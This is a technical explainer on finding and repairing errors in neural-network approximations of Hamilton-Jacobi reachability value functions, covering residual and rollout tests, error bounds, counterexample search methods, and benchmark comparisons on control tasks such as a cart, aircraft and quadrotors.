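# Finding and Repairing Errors in Neural Reachability Value Functions: Counterexample Search, Adaptive Sampling and Retraining

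## What a learned reachability value function is and how it is trained

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a method in control theory for finding the states from which a controller can keep a moving system from failing, regardless of wind, model error or an opponent's actions. It computes a value function, whose sign at each state shows whether that state is safe. Classical solvers compute this function on a grid. Their memory use and running time grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so in practice they handle at most about five. Since 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the function for systems with nine, ten or thirteen state variables. These networks make errors, and where the sign is wrong, an unsafe state can be classified as safe. Researchers therefore search for such states, move training samples towards likely errors, and retrain the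 network on the errors found.

### The value function and its equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, introduced the neural solver on which most of this research builds. In their setting the state x of a system changes according to

ẋ = f(x, u, d),

where u is the control and d the disturbance, each drawn from a bounded set. For an aircraft, d might be wind or the steering of a hostile aircraft nearby. A margin function l(x) measures how far the system is from failure. It is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, and the usual choice is the signed distance to that set. For a time horizon T, the value function is

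V(x, t) = inf over d, sup over u, of the minimum of l(x(τ)) for τ between t and T.

V is the smallest margin along the system's trajectory from x when the controller maximizes that margin and the disturbance minimizes it. We take the minimum over time because a single moment of failure makes the trajectory unsafe. States with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which no controller can guarantee avoiding failure within the horizon. The remaining states form the safe set.

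Nobody needs to try out every trajectory to find V, because it solves a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ⟨∇V, f(x, u, d)⟩.

The Hamiltonian H is the rate at which V changes through the system's motion when both sides play optimally. Both terms inside the minimum must be at least zero. l − V ≥ 0 because the smallest future margin cannot exceed the present one. The other term is at least zero because fewer moments remain as time passes, so the smallest remaining margin, V, can only stay constant or rise along the optimal trajectory. At least one term must also equal zero at every point. If the smallest margin occurs now, V = l, and if it occurs later, V stays constant until the system reaches that moment.

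V often has kinks, where ∇V does not exist. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes V more precisely as the viscosity solution of the equation. This means that V is continuous, satisfies the equation wherever V is smooth, and, at each kink, meets an inequality condition for every smooth function that touches V there.

The value function also defines a controller, which applies the u that attains the maximum in H. A common safety filter uses an ordinary controller while V is positive and switches to this safe control when V reaches zero. If the learned V is positive at a state where failure is unavoidable, the filter does not switch.

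### An example that can be checked by hand

One example is a double integrator: a cart on a rail with a wall at position 0. Its state is the position p and the velocity v, its control is an acceleration a between −1 and 1, and there is no disturbance. The position p must stay positive, so l = p.

Suppose the horizon is long enough for the cart to stop. If v ≥ 0, the cart is standing still or moving away from the wall, and the controller can keep it from ever coming closer than it is now. Hence V = p. If v < 0, the best the controller can do is accelerate away from the wall with a = 1. After s seconds the velocity is v + s and the position is p + vs + s²/2. The cart stops at s = −v, at position p − v²/2. No other control gives a higher velocity at any moment, so none gives a larger minimum, and

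V = p for v ≥ 0, and V = p − v²/2 for v < 0.

This V satisfies the equation. V does not depend on time, so ∂V/∂t = 0, and H = v·∂V/∂p + |∂V/∂v|. For v < 0, ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = −v, so H = v + |v| = 0, while l − V = v²/2 is positive. For v ≥ 0, ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = 0, so H = v ≥ 0 and l − V = 0. The minimum of H and l − V is zero in both cases.

The boundary of the safe set is the parabola p = v²/2 for negative v and the wall itself for all other v. A cart at p = 0.6 with v = −1 has V = 0.1 and stops 0.1 units short of the wall. At p = 0.4 with the same velocity, V is −0.1, and the cart will hit the wall even though it is still 0.4 units away.

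If the time left, τ = T − t, is too short for the cart to stop (v < −τ), the value is p + vτ + τ²/2 instead. At τ = 0 this equals p, the terminal condition.

### The discrete-time form

A simulator moves in steps, and there the equation becomes a recursion. With f(x, u) now standing for the next state, Wang and colleagues write the long-horizon version without disturbance as V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }. If a fixed policy chooses the control, the maximum drops out:

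V(x) = min{ l(x), V(f(x)) },

where f(x) is the next state under that policy. Unrolled, this is the smallest margin at any step of the simulated trajectory. It can never exceed the value under the best control.

On the cart, with full acceleration away from the wall and steps of half a second, the state (0.6, −1) leads to (0.225, −0.5) and then to (0.1, 0), where the cart can stay. The margins are 0.6, 0.225 and 0.1, the smallest is 0.1, and the formula p − v²/2 gives 0.1 at each of the three states. (Margins between steps go unchecked, so a coarse time step can miss a brief failure.)

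Any constant c no larger than the lowest margin also satisfies the recursion, since min{ l(x), c } = c. The recursion is not a contraction, meaning that applying it repeatedly need not bring two candidate functions closer together. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary reinforcement learning updates are therefore not guaranteed to find the right solution. Adding a discount factor γ below 1, as in V(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − γ)l(x) + γV(f(x)) }, fixes this. The discounted solution is slightly different from the undiscounted one and approaches it only as γ goes to 1.

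### Training a network on the equation

DeepReach works with the continuous-time equation. A network takes a state and a time and returns a learned value V̂(x, t). Nobody has the true values for a nine-dimensional system, so the training signal is the equation itself. Automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives of V̂, and the amount by which the left-hand side misses zero is the residual:

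r(x, t) = min{ ∂V̂/∂t + H(x, ∇V̂), l(x) − V̂(x, t) }.

The loss is the average of |r| over sampled states and times, called collocation points, plus a weight λ times the average of |V̂(x, T) − l(x)| over sampled states. The second, terminal term is essential because, as in discrete time, a constant function can satisfy the equation everywhere without providing any information about safety.

Bansal and Tomlin proceed as follows.

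1. They train the network on the terminal condition alone, for 10,000 iterations in their smallest example, until V̂(x, T) is close to l(x).
2. They add the residual and draw times from a short interval ending at T. The interval grows backward as training goes on, until it covers the whole horizon. The value at one time depends on the value slightly later, so correct values have to spread from the end towards the start.
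3. At each of 100,000 iterations they draw about 65,000 states uniformly from the state space and adjust the network to lower the loss.

The network is small, with three layers of 512 units. It uses sine activation functions because the loss depends on gradients, which the more common piecewise linear networks represent badly. In the paper's comparison, the other activation functions gave a mean squared error about ten times as large. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

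Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the need to balance the two parts of the loss by setting V̂(x, t) = l(x) + (T − t)·O(x, t), where O is the network's output. At t = T the second term vanishes, so the terminal condition holds exactly whatever the network has learned. At all other times, the network still has to learn from the residual. On a rocket-landing problem, this change to V̂ raised the share of the state space that they could verify as safe at a 99.99% level from 0.4% to 33.4%.

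### Why a small average loss leaves local errors

*Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) writes the residual part of the loss as an expected squared residual over a sampling distribution. This expectation can be tiny even when the residual is large on a small region. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, prove that if V̂ meets the terminal condition, never exceeds l, and has a residual no lower than −δ at every state and time, then V̂ exceeds the true value by at most δT. The proof relies on the residual bound holding everywhere, because a bound on the average does not limit the error at any particular state.

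In a nine-dimensional state space, a region one tenth as wide as the space along each axis fills one billionth of the volume. With 65,000 uniform points per iteration and 100,000 iterations, training would place only six or seven points in that region on average. The network interpolates there from the surrounding points, often well, but if it did so badly, the loss would barely increase. This is one reason to sample points non-uniformly.

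The residual can also understate an error in the value, because it depends on V̂ mostly through derivatives, and adding a constant to a function doesn't change its derivatives. Suppose V̂ for the cart is exact except in a small patch near v = −1.5, where it is 0.5 too high. Inside the patch, H is still zero and l − V̂ is still positive, so the residual is exactly zero. The residual is nonzero only at the edge of the patch, where V̂ rises and falls back.

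Bansal and Tomlin tested their network on Air3D, a pursuit game between two aircraft described by three relative coordinates, where a grid solver can compute the value function for comparison. The mean squared error was about 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. Even so, 0.43% of the volume was on the wrong side of the boundary. Givens and colleagues trained DeepReach, with the exact terminal condition, on the same game and on a six-dimensional version of it. The network labelled 0.2% of the unsafe states as safe in three dimensions and 1.2% in six. The learned value was higher than the true value at about a third of all states in three dimensions and about half in six, as one would expect from a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates equally.

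These percentages are small, and some results are better. For a five-dimensional car on a race track, Wang and colleagues report a false-safe rate that rounds to zero and a false-unsafe rate of 0.21%, though that track is comparatively easy. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as data-inefficient at the boundary of the reachable set, particularly in high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics and constraints. Near that boundary, a small error in the value can change its sign.

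### Correcting the set with one threshold

One might accept a few bad states and add a safety margin afterwards. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, worked out how large the margin has to be. They simulate the system under the controller derived from V̂ and define

δ = the highest learned value V̂(x, 0) of any state x whose simulated trajectory fails.

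Every state with V̂(x, 0) > δ is then safe under that controller. The exact δ can't be computed, so it is estimated by sampling. Each round draws a large sample of states above the current threshold, simulates the controller from each one, and raises the threshold to the highest learned value among the states that fail. This repeats until no state in a sample fails. With 75,683 states per round, it is nearly certain that at most 0.1% of the remaining set is unsafe.

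Because δ is a maximum, the single worst outlier sets it for the entire state space. In the cart example, with positions up to 4 and velocities between −2 and 2, if the faulty patch lies on the unsafe side of the parabola and touches it, then δ = 0.5, and the correction discards every state whose true value lies between 0 and 0.5. This removes about 14% of the safe area, however small the patch is. Lin and Bansal saw the same effect in a simple car model that they had deliberately undertrained. Its failures clustered around one heading, yet the threshold was 0.37, more than the radius of the obstacle, and it enlarged the unsafe set at every heading. Separate thresholds for different groups of states recovered 35% more safe volume. With full training the threshold for that car was practically zero, but in a nine-dimensional problem with three vehicles the correction still removed 26% of the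 predicted safe set. A follow-up, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023), allowed some failures in the sample. On the three-vehicle problem, the assured safe share of the state space rose from 0.56 to 0.81, while the safety level fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%, so a very small fraction of the states had caused the loss of a quarter of the space. On a rocket landing problem with no-go zones, no safe volume remained at the 99.99% level. A repair that lowered the highest false values and left the rest of the function unchanged would recover much of this volume.

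## Four ways to show that a learned value function is wrong

To repair a few bad states, researchers first have to find them, and they use four tests to check whether a state is bad.

1. The residual test computes r(x, t) and flags the point if |r| is above some tolerance.
2. The one-step test flags a predicted-safe state that lies in the failure set, or whose next state has a learned value of zero or less.
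3. The rollout test simulates the system from a predicted-safe state, under the learned controller and some disturbance, and flags the state if the trajectory enters the failure set.
4. The reference test compares V̂ with a value from a grid solver or a trajectory optimiser and flags a disagreement, above all a disagreement in sign.

Every flagged point is a counterexample, but each test refutes a different claim. A large residual shows that V̂ does not solve the equation at that point, and a failed rollout shows that the learned controller does not avoid failure from that state. The most important claim is that the state's label is correct, and neither test checks exactly that.

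### A falsely safe state with zero residual

In the cart example, with the wall at position 0 and a long horizon, suppose the network has learned V̂ = V + 0.02. For v < 0 the Hamiltonian is still zero, and l − V̂ = v²/2 − 0.02, which is positive when v is below −0.2, so the residual is exactly zero at all of those states. At v = −1 the learned value is p − 0.48, but the cart needs more than 0.5 units to stop. Every position between 0.48 and 0.50 is therefore falsely safe, and no residual test will detect the error.

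The residual is nonzero where the cart moves slowly towards the wall, stands still or moves away. In these states V̂ exceeds l, although the true value never does. Most of the states still have the right label, because adding 0.02 to a margin of 2 doesn't change its sign.

| State (p, v) | True value | Learned value | Residual | One-step test | Rollout test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, −1) | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | passes | fails |
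| (−0.01, 0) | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 | fails | fails |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.02 | −0.02 | passes | passes |

The first two states lie on one trajectory. Under full acceleration away from the wall, the cart moves in half-second steps from (0.49, −1) to (0.115, −0.5) and then to (−0.01, 0). The learned value is 0.01 at all three states, so no step leads from a predicted-safe state to a predicted-unsafe one. The one-step test detects the error only at the last state, where the cart is already through the wall and V̂ is still positive.

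Some recent networks guarantee V̂ ≤ l by subtracting a nonnegative quantity from l. In the cart example, however, capping the learned function at the margin, V̂ = min{V + 0.02, p}, still leaves (0.49, −1) falsely safe with zero residual. The only remaining violation is in the strip where v lies between −0.2 and 0. There V̂ = p, so H = v, which is negative.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove a lower bound on this violation when there is no disturbance and V̂ never exceeds l. If V̂ is too high by b at some state, then the amount by which ∂V̂/∂t + H falls below zero, added up over time along the learned controller's trajectory from that state, is at least b. On the cart, full braking from −0.2 to 0 takes 0.2 seconds, during which the violation shrinks from 0.2 to 0, so the total is 0.02, exactly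 the error in the value. There is therefore always a violation for a residual search to find, but it may be well downstream of the mislabelled state.

### From a bound on the residual to a bound on the value

The residual at one state says little about the error there, but a bound on the residual at all states does limit the error. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use a form of the equation in which l appears only at the end of the horizon:

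∂V/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V)} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Since min{0, H} is never positive, V at a fixed state never decreases as t approaches T, so it stays at or below l. In this form, the function V + 0.02 has zero residual everywhere, and its error appears only in the terminal condition, which it misses by 0.02.

Now suppose that, for every x and t,

|V̂(x, T) − l(x)| ≤ e1 and |∂V̂/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V̂)}| ≤ e2.

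Then |V̂(x, t) − V(x, t)| ≤ e1 + e2(T − t). To see why V̂ cannot be higher than that, lower it by the claimed error and show that the result lies below V. Let

W(x, t) = V̂(x, t) − e1 − e2(T − t).

1. At t = T, W = V̂ − e1, which is at most l.
2. The subtracted terms do not depend on x, so W has the same gradient and the same Hamiltonian as V̂. Its time derivative is larger by e2. Hence ∂W/∂t + min{0, H} ≥ 0.
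3. Because min{0, H} is at most 0 and also at most H, both ∂W/∂t ≥ 0 and ∂W/∂t + H ≥ 0.
4. Start at x at time t and always apply the control that attains the maximum in H. By the second inequality, W does not fall along the trajectory, whatever the disturbance does. At any later time s, then, W(x(s), s) ≥ W(x, t).
5. By the first inequality, W(x(s), s) ≤ W(x(s), T) ≤ l(x(s)). The margin at every later time is therefore at least W(x, t), and so V(x, t) ≥ W(x, t).

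The other direction follows from raising V̂ by the same amount. By the comparison principle, a standard theorem on viscosity solutions, the raised function lies above V, even where V has kinks. Solanki and colleagues use a slightly different argument that bounds V between the values of two modified games, in which a payoff of plus or minus e2 accrues at every moment.

Under the bound, a state is safe if V̂ is above e1 + e2(T − t), unsafe if V̂ is below −(e1 + e2(T − t)), and undecided otherwise. With e1 = 0.01, e2 = 0.05 and two seconds left, the undecided band extends 0.11 either side of zero. The band is wider when more time is left because a small residual can add up along a trajectory. If V̂ = V + 0.02, then e1 = 0.02 and e2 = 0, so the bound equals the actual error of 0.02.

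For falsely safe states, only the first half of the argument matters, and it requires only a lower bound on the residual. The one-sided bound by Givens and colleagues works this way. To obtain e1 and e2, Solanki and colleagues use an exhaustive solver and retrain on any counterexamples it returns.

### When the premises fail

The residual bound has to hold at literally every point. Even a bound that holds almost everywhere isn't enough. Imagine a boat that a current carries at speed 1 down a channel whose banks meet at a point. At distance x from that point, the banks are 2x to either side of the centreline. The boat can steer sideways at speed up to 1, y is its distance from the centreline, and the margin is l = 2x − |y|. A boat on the centreline gains nothing by steering, so with τ seconds left its value is 2x − 2τ. Now consider

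V̂ = 2x − |y| − τ.

V̂ satisfies the terminal condition exactly. Off the centreline, ∂V̂/∂t = 1 and H = −2 + 1 = −1, so the residual is zero. But on the centreline V̂ is too high by τ, because it includes progress towards the centre after the boat has already arrived there. With x = 1 and 1.5 seconds left, V̂ is 0.5 there, even though the boat will run out of channel after one second.

A smooth network would round off the ridge along y = 0, and within the rounded strip the residual would reach −1. That makes e2 = 1 and the error bound τ, which is correct. The strip can be so thin that training on an average loss misses it, but a boat on the centreline spends the whole trip there. Jang and Xiao prove that, without a disturbance, such errors can only overstate safety, because a Lipschitz function (one with bounded slope) with the exact terminal condition and zero residual almost everywhere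 is never below V.

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) proves that V̂ converges to V uniformly on bounded sets if the largest terminal error and the largest residual both go to zero. The theorem assumes that V is smooth, which excludes kinks. In practice, one can only compute the largest residual in a sample, but training on it can still help. Hofgard took a DeepReach network for the two-aircraft game that had been trained for 16 hours on the average residual, and five minutes of fine-tuning on the largest sampled residual visibly reduced its maximum error.

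Sampling can also estimate a bound that holds for most points. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 states and times and computed a bound that holds on 99% of the sampling distribution with 99.9% confidence. For DeepReach on the nine-dimensional three-vehicle problem, the bound was 0.083. They acknowledge that this is not the global bound their proof needs. The boat's strip is small enough to fit easily within the remaining 1%, where the bound may not hold.

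Then there is the edge of the domain. A solver checks the residual over a bounded box, but step 4 follows the trajectory wherever it goes. Take away the boat's steering and let it drift at speed 1 towards a weir at x = 0, with l = x, so that V = x − τ. Check the equation only for x between 1 and 4. The function

V̂ = max{x − τ, 1}

has the right terminal values in the box. It also has zero residual there, because it depends only on x − τ, which stays constant as the boat drifts. (Rounding off its corner changes nothing.) So e1 = e2 = 0 and the bound promises a perfect value function. At x = 2 with three seconds left, V̂ is 1, and after two seconds the boat goes over the weir. It left the box after one second, and outside the box nothing constrained V̂.

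Solanki and colleagues state their bound without assuming that trajectories stay inside the box. Hofgard does assume this, and says that rescaling all states to lie between −1 and 1 ensures it. I don't think it does, because rescaling changes the units and a trajectory can still leave the box.

 

The bound still holds for states that cannot reach the edge of the box in the time left. If the system moves no faster than C, those are the states inside the box and more than C(T − t) from its edge. For the drifting boat, they are the states with x − τ above 1, where V̂ is exact. For other states, one has to certify a larger box or count leaving the box as failure.

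All of this also assumes that H comes from the true dynamics. Givens and colleagues show that if ∂V̂/∂t + H is at least ε everywhere, V̂ remains below V even when the Hamiltonian is wrong by up to ε. They tested this in simulation by making the pursuing aircraft faster and the evading one slower by a fraction M. Collision rates held steady until M roughly equaled ε, then rose.

### Why the one-step conditions certify a set and not a value

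Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give up on the equation. A network will practically never satisfy an equation exactly, so they verify two implications instead. For a discrete-time system under a fixed policy, with f(x) the next state, these are

V̂(x) > 0 implies l(x) > 0, and V̂(x) > 0 implies V̂(f(x)) > 0.

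A constraint counterexample is a predicted-safe state that lies in the failure set, and an invariance counterexample is a predicted-safe state whose successor under the policy is not predicted safe. If neither kind exists, the predicted safe set is forward invariant and contains no failure states, so by induction every state in it is safe under that policy. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on this approach, with a gradient search for violations and periodic exhaustive verification.

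The induction uses only the sign of V̂. Multiplying V̂ by 100 ruins every value and leaves both conditions intact. The set can be much too small as well. For the cart, try

V̂ = p for v ≥ 0, and V̂ = p − v² for v < 0.

If V̂ is positive, so is p. Under full acceleration away from the wall, p − v² changes at the rate v − 2v = −v, which is positive while the cart is still approaching, so V̂ stays positive and both conditions hold. Yet at v = −1, V̂ is positive only at distances greater than 1, although 0.5 is enough, and its value is 0.5 too low. V + 0.02 fails the conditions, although its error is never more than 0.02. A function that is negative everywhere passes trivially, because it has no predicted-safe states to check. A report that a network passed these conditions should therefore also give the size of its safe set.

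Jang and Xiao use a slightly stronger continuous-time version, which requires V̂ ≤ l everywhere and ∂V̂/∂t + H ≥ 0 wherever V̂ ≥ 0. By steps 4 and 5 above, every state with V̂ ≥ 0 then keeps a nonnegative margin. Yang and colleagues only require that V̂ not change sign along the trajectory, but here it cannot decrease, so V̂ is also a lower bound on V at those states, though possibly a very loose one.

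A constraint counterexample proves that the network is wrong, because the state is in the failure set and the network labels it safe. An invariance counterexample shows only that two labels conflict. Suppose V̂ is right at (0.6, −1), where the cart can stop with 0.1 to spare, but wrongly negative at the next state, (0.225, −0.5). The test flags (0.6, −1), which is safe, although the error is the unsafe label at the next state. Lowering V̂ at (0.6, −1) to remove the conflict would add a second error.

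The induction also stops if the next state lies outside the box that the solver checked, even if V̂ is positive there.

### What a rollout proves

A rollout tries one control against one disturbance, whereas a safe label is a claim about the best control against the worst disturbance.

Without a disturbance, a rollout that survives shows that its starting state is safe for the simulated time, up to the accuracy of the simulator, because it has found a control that works. A failed rollout proves less, since another control might have worked. Suppose the slope ∂V̂/∂v has the wrong sign around (0.6, −1), so that the learned controller accelerates towards the wall. After a tenth of a second the cart is at (0.495, −1.1), where the true value is −0.11, and it can no longer stop before the wall. The rollout fails even though its starting state is safe, and V̂ may well label that state correctly.

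When there is a disturbance, surviving a simulated run doesn't prove that the starting state is safe, because a different disturbance might have caused a failure. Givens and colleagues started simulated aircraft from states that a grid solution had confirmed as safe. The evading aircraft flew straight until V̂ reached zero and then switched to the learned controller. With DeepReach, in the six-dimensional version of the game, 3.4% of the runs ended in a collision when the pursuer turned towards the evader as fast as it could. The rate rose to 9.8% when the pursuer took its steering from a separately trained value function, so testing with only the simple pursuer would have missed most of the failures. The learned pursuer isn't always the harder test, though. In the three-dimensional version, the collision rate was 4.6% against the simple pursuer and 4.0% against the learned one.

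All of those starting states were safe, so none of these collisions shows that V̂ mislabeled the starting state. Either V̂ was still positive at a later state from which a collision was already unavoidable, so the switch came too late, or the learned controller turned the wrong way. The cause matters little when deciding whether this filter is fit to use. Lin and Bansal's threshold, for instance, counts every state from which the learned controller fails, which is the right count for a filter that will use that controller. But the cause matters a great deal for a repair, because lowering V̂ at a safe starting state falsely marks that state as unsafe and may not correct the late switch or the slope that misdirected the controller.

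### What a reference value proves

Proving that a state is unsafe requires showing that every control fails, which rollouts under a single controller cannot do. A grid solver considers all controls, but its solution also has errors. Solanki and colleagues point out that kinks in V cause numerical inaccuracies and that it is hard to tell in advance how fine a grid has to be. In the cart example, the falsely safe band is 0.02 wide, so a grid solution that is off by 0.03 could not confirm it. Jang and Xiao therefore count a state as falsely safe only if the disagreement exceeds the grid's tolerance.

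*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) provides a stricter reference by computing a lower bound on the value over the continuous state space and, if the set of controls is finite, an upper bound too. Both bounds account for discretisation error. If V̂ is positive at a state where the upper bound is negative, the state is proven to be falsely safe, at least for the discrete-time model. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the state's correct label remains undecided.

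Higher-dimensional problems can sometimes be reduced to smaller ones. Givens and colleagues checked their six-dimensional game by converting each state to the three relative coordinates of the smaller game. Otherwise the reference has to come from an optimiser or sampled controls, and it can then prove errors in only one direction. Without a disturbance, any control sequence whose smallest margin is m proves that V is at least m, so V̂ is too low if it is below m. If V̂ is above m, either it is too high or the search missed a better control sequence.

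Jang and Xiao used a reference of this kind for a ten-dimensional quadrotor. They counted a state as safe if at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. Among densely packed obstacles, their network labelled 79% of these safe states correctly and the other 21% as unsafe. A DeepReach network trained separately for each scene labelled 99.7% of them correctly, but 0.29% of the rollouts from its predicted safe set ended in a collision. Sampled controls cannot show whether those rollouts began at unsafe states or whether the learned controller failed to avoid a collision that was avoidable.

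## Searching for states where the value function fails

The simplest way to choose states for these tests is to draw them at random, but this can miss rare failures. Suppose the value function fails at one state in a million. The chance that a million random samples include no failures is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three million samples.

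If N random samples contain no failure, the same calculation puts the failure rate below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/N)^N is close to e⁻³, which is about 0.05. A million samples without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 3 in a million. That limit holds only for the distribution the samples came from. A system that runs under a safety filter can spend much of its time near the boundary of the predicted safe set, where the value function is most likely to have the wrong sign, so it may encounter these errors at a rate far above the limit. Wang and colleagues add that guarantees from sampled rollouts bound the rate of violations and need not cover the worst case.

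Random testing also gets weaker as state variables are added. Suppose the value function is wrong in a region one twentieth as wide as the state space along each axis. A million uniform samples would hit that region about 2,500 times in two dimensions, but in six dimensions they would miss it entirely 98% of the time. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* tested retraining on violations found by uniform sampling. The network passed exhaustive verification after about 1,900 iterations on a pendulum with two state variables, but had not passed after 5,000 on a robot arm with six.

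### The search as an optimisation problem

A directed search uses the gradient of the network to move from a harmless state towards a bad one. Yang and colleagues turn each of their two one-step conditions into a constrained optimisation problem. In the sign convention used here, the problems are

- constraint counterexample: minimise l(x) subject to V̂(x) > 0,
- invariance counterexample: minimise V̂(f(x)) subject to V̂(x) > 0.

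The first search looks for the predicted-safe state deepest in the failure set, and the second looks for the predicted-safe state whose successor has the lowest learned value. Any predicted-safe state where either objective is zero or less is a counterexample, so neither search has to reach its minimum.

Projected gradient methods are the standard tool for finding inputs that fool image classifiers. There, the allowed inputs form a simple shape such as a box, and a step that leaves the box is easy to correct by clipping. Here the state must also stay in the predicted safe set, whose shape depends on the network. The obvious remedy is a backtracking line search:

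1. Start from a random state in the predicted safe set.
2. Take a step in the direction in which the objective falls fastest, and clip the result to the state space.
3. If V̂ is no longer positive there, go back and try a shorter step in the same direction, until one stays inside.
4. Repeat from the new state.

This works until the state comes close to the boundary. If the time step is short, x and f(x) are close together, so V̂(x) and V̂(f(x)) have nearly the same gradient. The direction that lowers the value of the next state then points almost straight out of the predicted safe set, so Step 3 rejects one trial after another and the search stalls.

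For the cart, the two gradients can be identical. Under full braking in half-second steps, V(f(x)) = V(x) whenever v is −0.5 or lower, because the stopping point doesn't change while the cart brakes. A search that starts at (0.6, −0.5) and takes small steps descends to the boundary at about (0.25, −0.71) and stays there. Suppose V̂ has the same faulty patch as before, 0.5 too high near v = −1.5. The patch contains many invariance counterexamples, since half a second of braking takes the cart out of it to a state that the network correctly labels unsafe. The search misses them because it cannot move along the boundary to the patch.

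### Searching along the boundary

One solution is to keep the search on the boundary throughout. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) developed this approach in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* for neural control barrier functions, a related kind of learned function. A control barrier function also marks a safe set by its sign, and at every state on the boundary some allowed control must keep the function from falling further. This condition applies only on the boundary, so any counterexample must be there.

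To find random starting points on the boundary, the search picks a state inside the set and a random neighbour, and if the line between them crosses the boundary, it keeps the crossing point. It then computes the gradient of the violation, removes the part that would move the state off the boundary, takes a step, and projects the state back to correct the small remaining drift. The violation is quick to compute because the rate of change is linear in the control, so its best value lies at a corner of the control set. On the cart, that means trying only a = 1 and a = −1. The search moves 500 states at once for 20 steps, and half of them are left over from the previous search.

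They tested the method on a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, which has ten state variables. After training, 99% of randomly sampled boundary states satisfied the condition, and the violations at the rest averaged 1.75. A longer run of the search found a violation of 15.19, a much worse error than random samples alone would have shown.

Yang and colleagues object that most of this projecting is unnecessary in discrete time. The state has to be near the boundary only at the end of the search, and sometimes not even then. If the policy lets the cart coast for half a second at v = −1, the cart moves half a unit and can go from a state with value 0.4 to one with value −0.1.

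Their own method, boundary-guided backtracking, lets the search move freely and turns it sideways only when a step would leave the set. Let g be the unit vector along which the violation grows fastest, and c the unit vector along which V̂ falls fastest, which near the boundary points outward. The method adds a third unit vector,

b = ((g·c)g − c) / ‖(g·c)g − c‖.

This b is perpendicular to g and has a component pointing back into the predicted safe set. The trial step number s, counting from zero, goes in the direction

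0.5ˢ g + (1 − 0.5ˢ) b,

and the method also multiplies its length by 0.8ˢ. The first trial follows g exactly, and each later one is shorter and turns further towards b.

Take a state on the boundary with g = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). Then g·c = 0.8, and

(g·c)g − c = (0, 0.8) − (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, 0),

so b = (−1, 0). The trials, in units of the base step length, go as follows.

| Trial | Direction | Step after shortening | Movement along c |
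|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.80 outward |
| s = 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.08 outward |
| s = 2 | (−0.75, 0.25) | (−0.48, 0.16) | 0.16 inward |

The first two trials leave the predicted safe set. The third stays inside, still raises the violation by 0.16, and moves the state 0.48 along the first axis. Ordinary backtracking would have tried (0, 1), (0, 0.8), (0, 0.64) and so on. These steps all point outward, so the state would not have moved.

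Moving along b should help the search because, to first order, a small step leaves the value of the next state unchanged and raises the value of the present one. An invariance counterexample requires such a gap between the two values. But if the two gradients are parallel, as on the correct part of the cart's value function, (g·c)g − c is zero and b is undefined. The local slope then gives no indication of which direction along the boundary leads to the faulty patch. In a trained network the gradients will usually differ slightly, and scaling b to unit length turns even a small difference into a full sideways step. The search is still local, so the method compensates by running it from 1,000 starting states at once.

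### How the three methods compare

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on nine control tasks. In each iteration, a method searches for counterexamples, and the network then trains on those found so far. The table gives the number of iterations until an exhaustive solver accepted the network, and the time in seconds, excluding the final proof. "Limit" means the run reached 100,000 iterations without success.

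| Task | State variables | Projection at every step | Ordinary backtracking | Boundary-guided backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 1,600 (25 s) | 1,200 (50 s) | 1,200 (29 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,500 (31 s) | 1,100 (55 s) | 1,100 (31 s) |
| Unicycle | 3 | limit | 54,100 (3,964 s) | 6,900 (175 s) |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 41,000 (916 s) | 33,100 (2,370 s) | 5,900 (185 s) |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 21,800 (578 s) | 3,100 (224 s) | 1,600 (55 s) |
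| Cart with pole | 4 | 43,800 (1,277 s) | 62,600 (4,590 s) | 2,400 (83 s) |
| Point mass | 4 | limit | 35,100 (3,199 s) | 8,600 (322 s) |
| Robot dog | 5 | limit | 51,500 (3,436 s) | 6,300 (334 s) |
| Robot arm | 6 | limit | limit | 25,200 (854 s) |

Projection hit the limit on four tasks, ordinary backtracking on one, and boundary-guided backtracking on none. With two state variables, the choice of method hardly matters, though projection takes slightly less time. With three or more, boundary-guided backtracking is the fastest on every task. On the cart with a pole, it is 55 times faster than ordinary backtracking because it needs about 26 times fewer iterations and each iteration takes about half as long.

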